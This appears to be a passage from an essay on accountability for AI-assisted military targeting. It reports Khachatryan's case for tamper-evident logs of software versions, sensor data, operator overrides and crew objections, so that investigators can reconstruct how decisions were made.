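Khachatryan wants systems to keep a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It would include the software version and settings, the sensor data the operator saw, the times of cues and warnings, and any moment when a person overrode the system or hesitated. He argues that such records also protect operators from unfair inferences. A commander could use them to show that the label changed from "launcher" to "truck" only after the missile had hit.

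When an AI system and a manned unit disagree, staff should also keep the crew's own words and record when the crew made the observation and when their report reached the commander. The commander's reason for preferring one source needs only a sentence, such as "crew could see only the cab". Reasons written after the strike are less credible, so a voice recording made at the time may be the best option when there are only seconds to decide. Staff should also note which checks they considered and why they left any out, so that a reviewer can tell whether a check was impossible or nobody thought of it.

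Software can log its output automatically, while a radio call may be recorded only in someone's notebook. Unless the headquarters records radio calls as carefully as the software's output, an investigator could find a complete history of the "launcher" label and no record that the crew objected.
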